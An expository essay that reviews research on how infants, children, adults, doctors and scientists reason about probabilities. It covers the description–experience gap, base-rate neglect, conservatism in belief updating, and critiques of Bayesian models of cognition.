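Most of the babies and preschoolers in these experiments watched someone draw balls from a box or put blocks on a machine, while most of the adults who seem to reason worse than they do read a paragraph of statistics. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, argue that this difference in method explains much of the contrast. A description–experience gap is a difference between the judgments people make from stated statistics and those they make after seeing the cases themselves. The idea comes from research on gambling, where people who read a lottery's odds choose differently from people who learn the odds by drawing from it.

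### What counts as experience?

Schulze and Hertwig use "experience" to mean interacting with a situation in a way that reveals its statistical structure, for instance by drawing samples one after another or watching events unfold. They use "description" to mean a summary in symbols, usually a text. They reviewed about twenty studies of infants and the tasks in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 summary of more than a dozen biases in adult judgment. They found that all the infant studies used experience, while all but two of the tasks in the 1974 article relied entirely on description.

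Babies can't do written problems, so the argument has to rest on adults and older children, who can do both written and experience-based tasks. If it is right, their answers should improve as a task comes closer to letting them experience the cases directly. Schulze and Hertwig treat description and experience as ends of a continuum and place natural frequencies between them, because a count such as "8 of the 10" still reflects the individual cases someone counted.

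Some of the infant evidence is hard to place on this continuum. A baby looking at a clear jar of lollipops sees the whole collection at once, as someone looking at an icon array does, but Schulze and Hertwig class the jar as experience and the array as description. The one-year-olds who watched films of bouncing objects could use the container's contents, but had no useful information from earlier outcomes. So "experience" covers both seeing a collection and watching outcomes accumulate, and these might help for different reasons.

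Experience does not guarantee success either. The preschoolers who chose between two boxes of plastic eggs could see the eggs and watched the experimenter draw them, but still did no better than chance. Schulze and Hertwig acknowledge such failures and allow for real developmental differences as well as the effect of format.

### Chips in the 1960s, stories in the 1970s

Research on adults went through a similar reversal. In 1967, the psychologists Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that probability theory was a good first approximation of how people make inferences. Seven years later, Tversky and Kahneman's article gave nearly the opposite impression.

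A typical experiment of the 1960s came from Ward Edwards's group at the University of Michigan. One bag holds 70 red poker chips and 30 blue, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. A coin toss decides which bag to use. The experimenter shows the participant 12 chips one at a time, presented as random draws from that bag, and returns each chip before the next draw. After every chip, the participant estimates the probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

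Suppose 8 of the 12 chips are red. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones:

posterior odds = 1 × (7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

That is a probability of about 0.97. Participants usually gave less extreme probabilities, a pattern called conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966) found in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* that this conservatism didn't depend on the prior probabilities or grow with the number of chips, but shrank when each chip carried less information. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), a chapter first published in 1968, Edwards described people's changes of opinion as "very orderly" and usually proportional to what Bayes's theorem gives.

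In 1972, Kahneman and Tversky turned the bags into a written problem about two decks of cards. Participants read about a sample and gave one answer. Suppose two thirds of the cards in the first deck are marked X and the rest O, and the second deck has the opposite proportions. Under Bayes's rule, the answer depends on how many more Xs than Os the sample contains, so 4 Xs and 2 Os make the first deck 4 times as probable as the second, while 8 Xs and 4 Os make it 16 times as probable. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by the ratio of Xs to Os, which is the same in both samples, and pay too little attention to sample size. Their study of engineers and lawyers followed a year later, and the view that people neglect base rates soon replaced the view that they are cautious Bayesians.

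The chip experiments relied on description as well as experience, so they don't establish that experience makes people too cautious and description makes them forget the base rate. The experimenter told participants what was in each bag and how the coin toss would choose between them, so participants experienced only the chips themselves. *How People Use Statistics* (2023) remarks that it is odd that people underreact to evidence in Edwards's problems and overreact in Kahneman and Tversky's, even though both state the priors and likelihoods as numbers.

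The two findings don't contradict each other. A coin toss makes the prior odds even, so ignoring the base rate wouldn't change a person's answer in the chip experiment. A single habit could also produce both errors. Someone who always took the square root of the odds, for both the prior and the evidence, would turn the odds of 30 to 1 after the 12 chips into about 5.4 to 1 and answer 84 per cent, which looks conservative. If the prior odds were instead 1 to 100 and the evidence favoured the rare possibility by 4 to 1, the correct posterior would be 1/26, or about 4 per cent. She would combine 1 to 10 with 2 to 1 and answer 17 per cent, which looks like base-rate neglect. Random error in people's answers could have a similar effect, because an estimate that should be near 0 or 100 per cent has more room to err towards the middle.

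### How the experiments changed

In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) examined the methods of 604 experiments. The table compares 163 experiments from Peterson and Beach's review with the 30 in the four papers Kahneman and Tversky published between 1971 and 1973.

| Feature | Experiments in the 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–1973 |
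| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used objects that were physically present | 66% | 3% |
| Concerned people instead of objects | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |

The newer style became the norm. In 70 later papers on Bayesian reasoning, the median participant gave 7 answers. Payment doesn't seem to explain the change in conclusions, since similar shares of the older experiments (37 per cent) and Kahneman and Tversky's (33 per cent) offered some incentive.

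The methods changed when the conclusions did, but these figures don't show that one change caused the other. The move from poker chips to people also matters, because a story about an engineer can call up a stereotype. Lejarraga and Hertwig also found that they couldn't compare the accuracy of the two groups directly, because Edwards and his colleagues plotted hundreds of estimates from each of five people, while Kahneman and Tversky reported one typical answer for each group of about 56.

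Experiments that compare the formats side by side are more informative. In one by Bonnie Armstrong and Julia Spaniol, described by Lejarraga and Hertwig, 160 younger and older adults learned about medical screening tests either from a passage of statistics or from a slideshow of representative patients. Their errors in estimating probabilities were about five times as large with the passage. In an older experiment, people guessed from photographs whether someone was for or against using seat belts. Those who had learned from feedback that 80 per cent were in favour guessed "for" about 80 per cent of the time, and those without feedback did so about half the time. This is weaker evidence for a gap, because the second group had no base rate to neglect unless someone had told them about the 80 per cent.

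### Twenty-five cards

Schulze and Hertwig (2022), in *Experiencing statistical information improves children’s and adults’ inferences*, tested 100 children aged 8 to 11 and 100 adults aged 19 to 35. Half of each age group read the problems in percentages, and the other half saw the cases on cards. Each participant worked on two Bayesian problems and earned a euro for each correct answer.

In one problem, the cold has hurt the hands of 40 per cent of the people in a town. Ninety per cent of the people with hurt hands wear gloves, and so do 40 per cent of those with healthy hands. You meet someone in gloves. What is the probability that their hands are hurt? People with hurt hands and gloves make up 36 per cent of the town (40% × 90%), and people with healthy hands and gloves make up 24 per cent (60% × 40%). The probability is therefore 36/(36 + 24), or 60 per cent.

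In the card version, the experimenter shuffled a deck of 25 cards, each showing one person from the town. She drew the cards one by one, said what each showed or had the participant say it, and sorted them into four groups by whether the person had hurt hands and whether the person wore gloves. The participant then learned that 10 of the 25 people had hurt their hands, and that 9 of those 10 and 6 of the other 15 wore gloves. Participants could study and rearrange the cards for as long as they liked before filling in "___ out of ___" to say how many of the people in gloves had hurt hands. The correct answer is 9 out of 15.

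| | Correct answers, percentages | Correct answers, cards | Solved both problems, percentages | Solved both problems, cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 3% | 53% | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Adults | 18% | 79% | 3 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

Even the 3 per cent overstates how well the children reasoned. It comes from three correct answers, all to the problem about gloves. Two of those three children had apparently subtracted the 40 per cent for healthy people in gloves from 100, which happens to give the correct answer, 60. They did the equivalent on the other problem and got it wrong.

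The same people also worked on problems about combinations. One described a sporty boy called Tim and asked how likely he was to play soccer, to play an instrument, and to do both. Doing both can't be more likely than playing an instrument, but people often rank it higher because soccer suits Tim. Children followed this rule in 19 per cent of the written problems and 84 per cent of those with cards. For adults, the figures were 48 and 95 per cent.

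Adults did better than children in each format, but the children with cards did far better than the adults with percentages. Schulze and Hertwig point out that if they had tested only those last two groups, they would have concluded that children reason better than adults. Comparing a baby who watches a box with an adult who reads a word problem could mislead in the same way.

### What else changed with the cards?

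The formats differed in more than whether people watched the cards come out one by one. The people with cards also received the totals as natural frequencies, answered with a count instead of a percentage, and had the cases sorted in front of them. A child could solve the gloves problem by looking at the two piles, one of nine cards and one of six, without remembering how the cards had arrived, or by using the totals alone. Percentages may also be a poor baseline at this age, as they were in Beijing.

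The adults who read percentages worked alone, while everyone else had an experimenter who read the problems aloud and invited questions. This difference could have widened the gap for adults, but not for children, whose gap was nearly as large.

The study's pilot suggests that drawing the cards one by one may have added very little. Ten children and ten adults tried the problems in natural frequencies with an icon array but no card drawing. On the two Bayesian problems the researchers later used, the children were right 50 per cent of the time and the adults 75 per cent, compared with 53 and 79 per cent with the cards. The pilot groups were tiny, and their figures are probably a little high because the researchers chose those two problems for how well people had done on them. But the figures fit with earlier results: Berlin fourth-graders did about as well with Gigerenzer and colleagues'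 icon arrays, and so did the adult students in Beijing with written counts alone.

Being able to touch the cards may matter too. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* argues that adults reason successfully partly through what they can do, and actually do, with such materials. Cards that someone can pick up and move would have this benefit whether they arrive one by one or all at once.

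To isolate the effect of experience, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same cards, layout, totals, question and help, but let one group watch the cards arrive while the other found them already laid out. Schulze and Hertwig call for a comparison like this. It would also help to run a version in which the experimenter takes each card away after showing it and never gives the totals. Participants would then have to rely on what they had learned from seeing the cards, as people usually do outside a laboratory.

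Schulze and Hertwig (2021) anticipated the objection that experience merely makes a task easier. They replied that the word "easier" only redescribes the results unless someone specifies which mental steps the format removes. In the gloves problem, the cards remove the need for the same arithmetic as natural frequencies do. This convincingly explains why the cards helped, but the explanation applies just as well to a printed picture.

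### A prior learned over 1,600 tries

A child who watches 25 cards before being told the totals can learn little from the cards. In *Young children combine sensory cues with learned information*, Bejjanki, Randrup and Aslin (2019) had six- and seven-year-olds learn a prior from experience alone. Each child played 1,600 rounds of a tablet game over two days. In each round, a cloud of eight dots showed roughly where an invisible bucket was. The child touched the screen to guess, and a red dot then showed where the bucket had been. The bucket moved between rounds but stayed near a usual spot, which the child could learn.

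For positions on a screen, Bayes's rule amounts to a weighted average. The best guess lies between the centre of the dots and the usual spot, and the weight on the dots is:

w = (1/σ_d²) ÷ (1/σ_d² + 1/σ_p²)

Here σ_d² is the variance of the error in the centre of the dots, and σ_p² is the variance of the bucket's position around its usual spot. The table applies the formula to the spreads in the game, measured as standard deviations in pixels, and accounts for the centre of eight dots being more reliable than a single dot.

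| Spread of the dots | Correct weight on the dots, bucket close to its usual spot (20) | Correct weight on the dots, bucket less close (40) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

In the first experiment, the bucket had two usual spots, one on each side of the screen. It stayed close to one and moved further from the other, and the colour of the dots showed which spot applied. The eight children touched the centre of the dots almost regardless of the usual spot, giving the centre a weight near 1 even at the end. But they had learned the usual spots. On some tries they saw only a coloured box and no dots, and after the first few hundred tries these touches were about right on average. The children hardly used the usual spots once they had other evidence, which looks a lot like base-rate neglect, even though they had learned the base rate from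 experience and not from a description.

The second experiment tested eight new children with only one usual spot. This time the children relied less on the dots when the dots were more spread out, and this effect grew with practice. Their results didn't differ detectably from those of adults who had played the same game. Bejjanki and colleagues conclude that children of this age can combine a prior with uncertain evidence, but that keeping track of two priors is too much for them.

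That may well be right, but a test of eight children could have detected only a large difference from adults. The second experiment also kept the prior the same throughout. A child who had learned the bucket's usual spot and guessed closer to it whenever the dots looked scattered would produce much the same pattern, without knowing how much the bucket's position varied. To rule this out, an experiment would need two priors of different reliability.

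Claire Chambers and colleagues had tried this in 2018, using one prior at a time for blocks of 120 trials. Children aged six to eight trusted the evidence less when it was more spread out, as adults do, but took no account of how reliable each prior was. Bejjanki and colleagues consider that task harder than one of their own and easier than the other, which would explain the intermediate result. Their explanation is plausible for all three experiments, but children this young did not adjust for the reliability of the prior in any of them.

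Other studies give children two pieces of evidence at once, such as the look and the feel of an object. Adults give more weight to whichever is more reliable. Children younger than about 8 to 12 often rely mostly on one, regardless of which is more reliable. Complexity is a less likely explanation here, as Bejjanki and colleagues acknowledge, because everything the child needs is in front of her. One proposal is that children use one sense to calibrate another, instead of averaging the two, because their senses are still changing. Marko Nardini and colleagues found in 2010 that adults couldn't help combining two visual cues to a surface's slant, while children under eight kept the cues separate, which made it easier for them to notice when the cues disagreed. These tasks involve two likelihoods instead of a prior and a likelihood, so the results don't directly contradict those from the bucket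 game. But the children still departed from Bayes's rule, even though the tasks required no percentages or word problems.

### When experience misleads

Even Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article describes errors that people made from experience. In one of its two exceptions to the written format, participants listened to a list of men's and women's names, some of them famous, and judged whether it had more men or women. They had heard every name, but they judged by the ones that came to mind most easily.

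A more common problem is that experience is limited. Suppose a lottery ticket pays nothing 19 times in 20 and £100 the other time, so it is worth £5 on average. Someone who tries it ten times has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of never winning. If she never wins, she will probably refuse to pay even £1 for a ticket, which is reasonable given what she has seen. People who learn from experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, while people who read the odds tend to choose as if they were more likely. *A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience* lists reliance on small samples among the main explanations for this gap in gambling. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives vaccination as an example of the gap. Parents who read about a rare side effect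 may overestimate the danger, while doctors who have vaccinated many children without seeing it may underestimate it.

Small samples can mislead people even about a fair coin. In 20 tosses, the chance of never getting four heads in a row is 52 per cent, but the chance of never getting three heads followed by a tail is only 25 per cent. The two patterns are equally common on average, but runs of four heads can overlap, so they are concentrated in fewer sequences. A person who watches many short sequences will therefore see three heads followed by a tail in more of them than four heads in a row. She could easily come to believe that a tail is due after three heads, although heads and tails are still equally likely.

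People can also learn a base rate and use it badly. If one option wins 70 per cent of the time and the other 30, people who choose repeatedly tend to pick each about as often as it wins. This makes them right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas always choosing the better option would make them right 70 per cent of the time. The sampling hypothesis predicts a similar pattern for children. Schulze and Hertwig suggest that choosing this way may be a habit from everyday settings where it helps, such as when many people compete for the same resource.

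More experience doesn't help if the sample is biased. A child bitten by the first dog she meets may avoid dogs, and so never meet the friendly ones that would change her mind. Adults often assume a sample is representative without asking how it arose. The 15-month-olds with the squeaky balls seemed to do better, since they generalised less when the experimenter appeared to have picked the balls on purpose.

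Description can make up for some of these weaknesses. In the Iowa gambling task, players have to learn from wins and losses which options pay best, which relies heavily on memory. Children aged 7 to 11 did considerably better when researchers told them about the options before they played.

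## Do scientists show the same split between practice and explicit answers?

Psychologists often compare young children to scientists, as Gopnik did in the title of *Scientific Thinking in Young Children*. If scientists weigh evidence well in their work but fail written probability problems, it would be less surprising that a preschooler can figure out how a machine works but can't give a numerical answer. Researchers have much more evidence about how trained people do on these problems than about how they reason at work.

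### A positive test for a rare disease

In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals the following question: A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease?

Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease, and we assume the test detects it. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18 per cent of the respondents gave this answer, while 45 per cent said the chance was 95 per cent.

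Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014, and the results had hardly changed. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 14 of 61 respondents answered correctly, including 2 of 10 medical students and 6 of 25 senior doctors. The most common answer was still 95 per cent.

The question doesn't say how often the test detects the disease, and someone who took "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are false would be right to answer 95 per cent. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby clarified both points in a version that also used counts, and Johnson and Tubau report that 72 per cent of participants solved it. Because the wording and the number format changed together, the result doesn't show how much the unclear wording mattered.

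A problem about breast cancer leaves less room for misreading. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, describes giving it to 160 gynaecologists. One per cent of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 90 per cent of them and for 9 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 women, 9 with cancer and about 89 without it test positive, so a woman with a positive result has about a 9 per cent chance (9 in 98) of having cancer. Sixty per cent of the gynaecologists put the chance at 80 to 90 per cent. Another 19 per cent said 1 per cent, which is the base rate and gives the positive mammogram no weight. Martignon and Erickson, in *Proto-Bayesian Reasoning of Children in Fourth*, report that 21 per cent of the answers were correct.

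After one training session on turning such figures into counts, 87 per cent of the gynaecologists could work out the answer. Most of them had evidently been able to use such a method but had not known one.

Doctors can also go wrong before they see any test result. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* covers 414 family doctors with an average of 17 years' experience. For a patient whose chance of breast cancer was 0.2 per cent, their median estimate before any test was 10 per cent. A positive result from the mammogram in Gigerenzer's problem should raise a prior of 0.2 per cent to 2 per cent and a prior of 10 per cent to 53 per cent, so a doctor who started from the higher prior and applied Bayes's rule correctly would still greatly overestimate the patient's risk. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and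 After Testing* describes similar overestimates by doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care. These clinicians hadn't learned the base rates from years of seeing patients, perhaps because patients who turn out to have cancer are easier to remember than those who don't.

### How researchers read results

Research psychologists, unlike most doctors, test hypotheses for a living. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman gave questionnaires to people at two professional meetings, one of them for mathematical psychologists. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed a theory with z = 2.23, a result 2.23 standard errors from zero. Respondents had to estimate the chance that 10 more people, analysed separately, would also give a significant result.

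If the true effect equals the observed effect, a sample of 10 people should give an average z of 2.23 × √(10/20), or 1.58, because a smaller sample is noisier. The test in the question requires 1.645, so the chance of a significant result is a little under half. A Bayesian who began with no view about the size of the effect would say 48 per cent. The median answer was 85 per cent, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40 and 60 per cent.

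Another question described a researcher who tests 15 people and gets a significant result, t = 2.46 (t is a close relative of z). A second researcher repeats the study with 15 more people and gets a weaker result in the same direction. Most respondents said that a t of 1.70 in the second study would be a failure to replicate. But pooling the two studies gives a t of about 3.00, so the second study strengthens the case for the effect. If reading it would have made the respondents less confident in the effect, their beliefs would have moved in the wrong direction, which is a more basic mistake than moving by the wrong amount. However, they were judging what to call the result, and might not have become less confident in the effect.

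This faith in small samples showed up in published research too. Tversky and Kahneman cite a review by the statistician Jacob Cohen, who calculated how likely the studies in one volume of a leading psychology journal were to detect real effects. The average chance of detecting a medium-sized effect was 48 per cent. A psychologist who chooses the smallest sample in which the expected effect would be significant has about this chance of detecting it, because the observed effect is as likely to be smaller than expected as larger.

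Surveys about p-values test something closer to Bayes's rule. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the actual ones if there is no real effect. People often mistake it for the probability that there is no effect, given the results, which can't be calculated without a prior. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a 50 per cent chance of detecting each true one and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm for each of the others. They will get 50 correct significant results and 45 false ones, so nearly half of their significant findings will be wrong even though every one has a p-value below 0.05.

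In *Beyond psychology*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,479 researchers and students in China from many fields. Most couldn't interpret p-values and confidence intervals correctly, whatever their field or seniority, and most were confident in their wrong answers.

In the best-known survey on confidence intervals, *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues told 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology that a professor had reported a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 0.4. The participants then judged six statements about the interval, all false. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, about 2 per cent rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) report that the researchers accepted more than three of the statements on average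 and didn't clearly outperform students who had never had a statistics lecture.

They also acknowledge a criticism by Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich, who argued that some of the statements could be correct. Strictly, "95 per cent" means that the procedure captures the true value in 95 per cent of repeated studies, not that this particular interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing it. But in simple cases, a Bayesian who started with no view about the value would give this interval that probability. A researcher who reads it that way has the definition wrong but hasn't necessarily drawn a bad conclusion from the data. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of poor reasoning than the questions about mammograms and small samples, where the wrong answers were far off.

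### Psychologists who changed their minds

McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, recorded psychologists' beliefs about well-known experiments while large teams of laboratories were repeating them, before the results came in. The psychologists, who included graduate students, read summaries of up to three of the original studies. For each, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, defined as a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations between the groups. Between a year and eighteen months later, 1,096 of them read the results of the replications and estimated the probability again.

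McDiarmid's benchmark is the same kind of weighted average as in the bucket game. Suppose a psychologist estimates the effect at 0.25 and is 85 per cent sure that it is more than 0.1. If her uncertainty follows a normal curve, its standard deviation is about 0.145. The replication's estimate is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each estimate by one over its variance gives the replication 89 per cent of the weight, so her new estimate should be 0.07. The probability that the effect is more than 0.1 should fall from 85 per cent to 27 per cent.

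The table shows the average probability psychologists assigned to an effect being more than trivial. The last two rows include only psychologists who gave the replication the highest quality rating and saw only minor differences from the original.

| Cases | Before the replication | After it | Bayesian benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence should fall | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Confidence should rise | 68% | 80% | 97% |
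| Should fall, replication rated highly | Not given | 17% | 4% |
| Should rise, replication rated highly | Not given | 83% | 98% |

The psychologists revised their beliefs in the right direction, and by a lot when a replication went badly, but they should have revised them more. Going by the averages, disappointing replications should have divided the odds in favour of an effect by about 30, and the psychologists divided them by about 4. This looks like the conservatism that Edwards found with poker chips.

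Stubbornness doesn't seem to be the reason. McDiarmid had asked some participants beforehand how they would respond to various possible results, and psychologists later changed their beliefs at least as much as those participants had predicted. People who had believed in an effect showed little sign of becoming more critical of the replication's methods once they knew it had failed. Those who most wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence more than others did, although they ended up very slightly more confident than people who had started out equally confident. Psychologists' self-rated expertise in bias made no difference.

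The benchmark may be too strict, because it assumes that every replication tests exactly the same effect as the original study. A psychologist who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a failed replication had nothing to do with the original effect would be right to stop at about 28 per cent. But that much distrust is hard to reconcile with the people who gave the replications the highest possible rating and still fell short of the benchmark. McDiarmid calculates that their final answers would match the model only if they had also started out far more certain than their answers implied, with a standard deviation about 2.75 times smaller.

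Tversky and Kahneman thought their respondents were far from conservative, because they were more certain than the data justified. The two results are compatible if researchers pay too little attention to sample size. Someone who gives every study about the same weight will be too impressed by a study of 20 people and not impressed enough by one of 7,000, the size of some of the replications McDiarmid used. He didn't test this explanation, but he could have by comparing replications of different sizes.

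His study isn't a pure test of practice either, because the participants gave percentages, as the doctors did. They didn't have to decide whether to cite a finding, teach it or build an experiment on it. A psychologist who says 28 per cent might stop teaching the effect or keep it in her lectures.

### Prout's hypothesis and the weight of chlorine

Letters and publications are the only evidence of how past scientists reasoned. Some philosophers have tried to show that these scientists' decisions were reasonable by assigning them probabilities and applying Bayes's rule.

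Philosophers who ask whether scientists reason like Bayesians have mostly looked at failed predictions. A theory predicts something only with the help of other assumptions, so when the prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine whether to give up the theory or one of the assumptions. In 1853, the astronomer John Couch Adams showed that Newton's theory explained only about half of a gradual acceleration in the moon's motion. Astronomers kept the theory. In 1979, the philosopher Jon Dorling assigned these astronomers a prior probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the assumption that nothing like tidal friction was affecting the result. With the likelihoods he chose, Adams's result left the probability of the theory at almost 0.9 and lowered that of the assumption to 0.003.

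Colin Howson and Peter Urbach worked through a similar case from chemistry in their book *Scientific Reasoning*. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at 35.83. Prout and some other chemists kept the hypothesis and blamed the measurement. Howson and Urbach assigned these chemists a prior probability of 0.9 for the hypothesis and 0.6 for the accuracy of the measurement.

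| Prout's hypothesis | Measurement | Prior | Likelihood of 35.83 | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Accurate | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Inaccurate | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Wrong | Accurate | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Wrong | Inaccurate | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Confidence in the hypothesis falls from 0.90 to 0.88, while confidence in the measurement falls from 0.60 to 0.07, so on these numbers Prout was right to attribute the conflict to laboratory error.

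But a chemist who gave the hypothesis a prior probability of 0.6 and the measurement 0.95 should abandon the hypothesis, because with the same likelihoods her confidence in it falls to 0.13. Since nobody asked Prout for his prior, a philosopher can choose one that justifies whatever he did. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has raised objections of this kind.

A Bayesian can fairly reply that chemists with different priors were entitled to disagree. That supports Bayes's rule as a standard for scientists, but it isn't evidence that Prout followed it. A chemist who was simply attached to his own idea, and never considered how reliable the measurement was, would have made the same decision.

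A reconstruction of one decision is more convincing if the same numbers also explain the next. Suppose a second chemist uses an unrelated method, also with a 0.6 chance of being accurate, and gets 35.83 again. If Prout is right, both methods were wrong and agreed by chance. Confidence in the hypothesis should now drop from 0.88 to about 0.14, and a chemist who kept blaming the measurements would no longer fit the model. Some chemists did change their minds. Jean Stas favoured the hypothesis at first, but in 1860, after careful measurements of his own, he called it an illusion. He changed his mind in the direction Bayes's rule predicts, though this doesn't show whether he did so at the right point.

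The likelihoods are guesses too, especially in the rows where Prout is wrong. Chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.45 because chlorine is a mixture of atoms that weigh close to 35 and 37. So Prout was nearly right about the individual atoms, although the chemists were right that the average wasn't a whole number. Nobody in 1815 had thought of such a mixture, so nobody could have said how probable a value of 35.83 was if chlorine was one.

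### Children and scientists

Trained adults and children make some of the same mistakes. The gynaecologists who answered 80 to 90 per cent gave roughly the probability of a positive test given cancer, instead of the probability of cancer given a positive test. The children in Berlin who answered "4 out of 5" in the problem about wands and hats made the same kind of mistake.

But the psychologists who read about replications also had to answer with percentages, and their answers were much more sensible than the doctors'. They formed a view first and revised it later, while the doctors received every figure at once, which is what Girotto and Pighin object to in such problems. So for scientists, the important difference may be between revising a belief they already hold and calculating one from someone else's numbers, rather than between practice and explicit answers. The same could be true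 of the five-year-olds who changed their guess about a hidden chip when they heard it was square.

The comparison between children and scientists fails when people use the success of science as evidence about how individual scientists think, because scientists also have instruments, written records and colleagues who look for their mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a psychologist who finds that four of the first five infants she tests prefer the same toy. She may feel that she has discovered something, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance three times in eight. A significance test will stop her from publishing the result, whereas a child who has tried five blocks has no similar check.

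Even with these safeguards, many mistakes get into print. McDiarmid reports that laboratories around the world retested 51 prominent psychological findings in three large projects and confirmed only 55 per cent of them. A field can correct itself this way even if many of its members change their minds too slowly, as long as some repeat the experiments and others read the results.

Doctors also have safeguards, which is one reason not to judge their work by their quiz answers. In the Harvard question, a patient who tests positive once for the rare disease has a 2 per cent chance of having it. A second positive result from an independent, equally accurate test raises the chance to 29 per cent. A doctor who believes the first figure is 95 per cent, but always orders a second test before treating anyone, will do much less harm than we would expect from her answer.

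A fairer comparison would have scientists work out an unfamiliar machine's rule alone, without notes or statistics. The university students who tried the machine that needs two blickets were in roughly this position, and they were slower than four-year-olds to accept how it worked.

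## Could a Bayesian model fit whatever children do?

Gopnik explained results like the university students' by saying that adults have stronger priors. In a forum thread about her Slate article, *[Link] Are Children Natural Bayesians?*, one reader called the adults' behaviour "still perfectly Bayesian" for that reason. Another complained that on a standard this vague, one could just as easily call children natural frequentists (statisticians who do without priors) or followers of the philosopher Karl Popper. It isn't clear what behaviour would count as non-Bayesian if the label fits both children who change their minds and adults who see the same evidence and don't.

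Several psychologists made this objection between 2011 and 2013. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that researchers who try to explain behaviour purely by what would be rational ignore how the mind works and rarely measure the environment they assume people have adapted to. This, they said, leaves few limits on what researchers can assume. A year later, Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that if the data had turned out differently, researchers would have built a different Bayesian model and still concluded that the mind is close to optimal.

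### What a modeller can adjust

The most obvious part of a Bayesian model to adjust is the prior. Objects seem to move more slowly when they are hard to see, and one model explains this with a prior that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the visual evidence is poor. The model's builders admitted that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem faster in poor viewing conditions. Bowers and Davis report that defenders of the Bayesian account replied that it could fit this finding too, with a prior that rises at high speeds.

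A modeller can also adjust what people are assumed to want. Goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. One group of researchers argued that jumping early is optimal, because a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal while standing still. If goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called that optimal too, because it stops more goals. Similarly, the babies who squeezed a yellow ball that probably wouldn't squeak seem to have made a mistake, unless they had nothing to lose by squeezing it. They probably didn't, but nobody tested this, for instance by making babies give up another toy first.

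Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, pointed out that a model's predictions depend on the rule it uses to turn a belief into an answer. In one experiment they criticise, adults saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and judged which one a speaker meant by "blue". The model assumed that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so someone who meant the blue circle would say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. If the speaker was equally likely to mean any of the objects, the probability that "blue" meant the blue square is then 60 per cent. If speakers instead always chose the most specific word, they would never call the circle "blue", and the probability would be 100 per cent.

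Marcus and Davis also argue that researchers favour tasks on which people do well. One model, which assumes that people know Newton's laws but see the positions of objects slightly wrongly, closely predicted how adults judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to weights on a balance beam, and it predicted that people would get a wide range of these problems right every time. But children and many adults make mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring how far they are from the middle.

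This example is hard to reconcile with the claim that Bayesian models can explain anything, because a Bayesian model produced a clear prediction that was wrong. Failure was possible because Marcus and Davis changed the task but kept the model's assumptions the same.

### Three ways to repair one percentage

The blicket experiments allow a similar check. When Griffiths and colleagues taught four-year-olds that blickets were rare, 87 per cent still called a block a blicket after seeing it set off the machine in a single pair. Bayes's rule gives 1/(2−r), which is 0.55 if r is the 1/6 they had been shown. To make the model fit, we can solve for r instead:

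1/(2−r) = 0.87, so r = 2 − 1/0.87 ≈ 0.85

The children's answers now look perfectly Bayesian, provided that they believed 85 per cent of the blocks were blickets.

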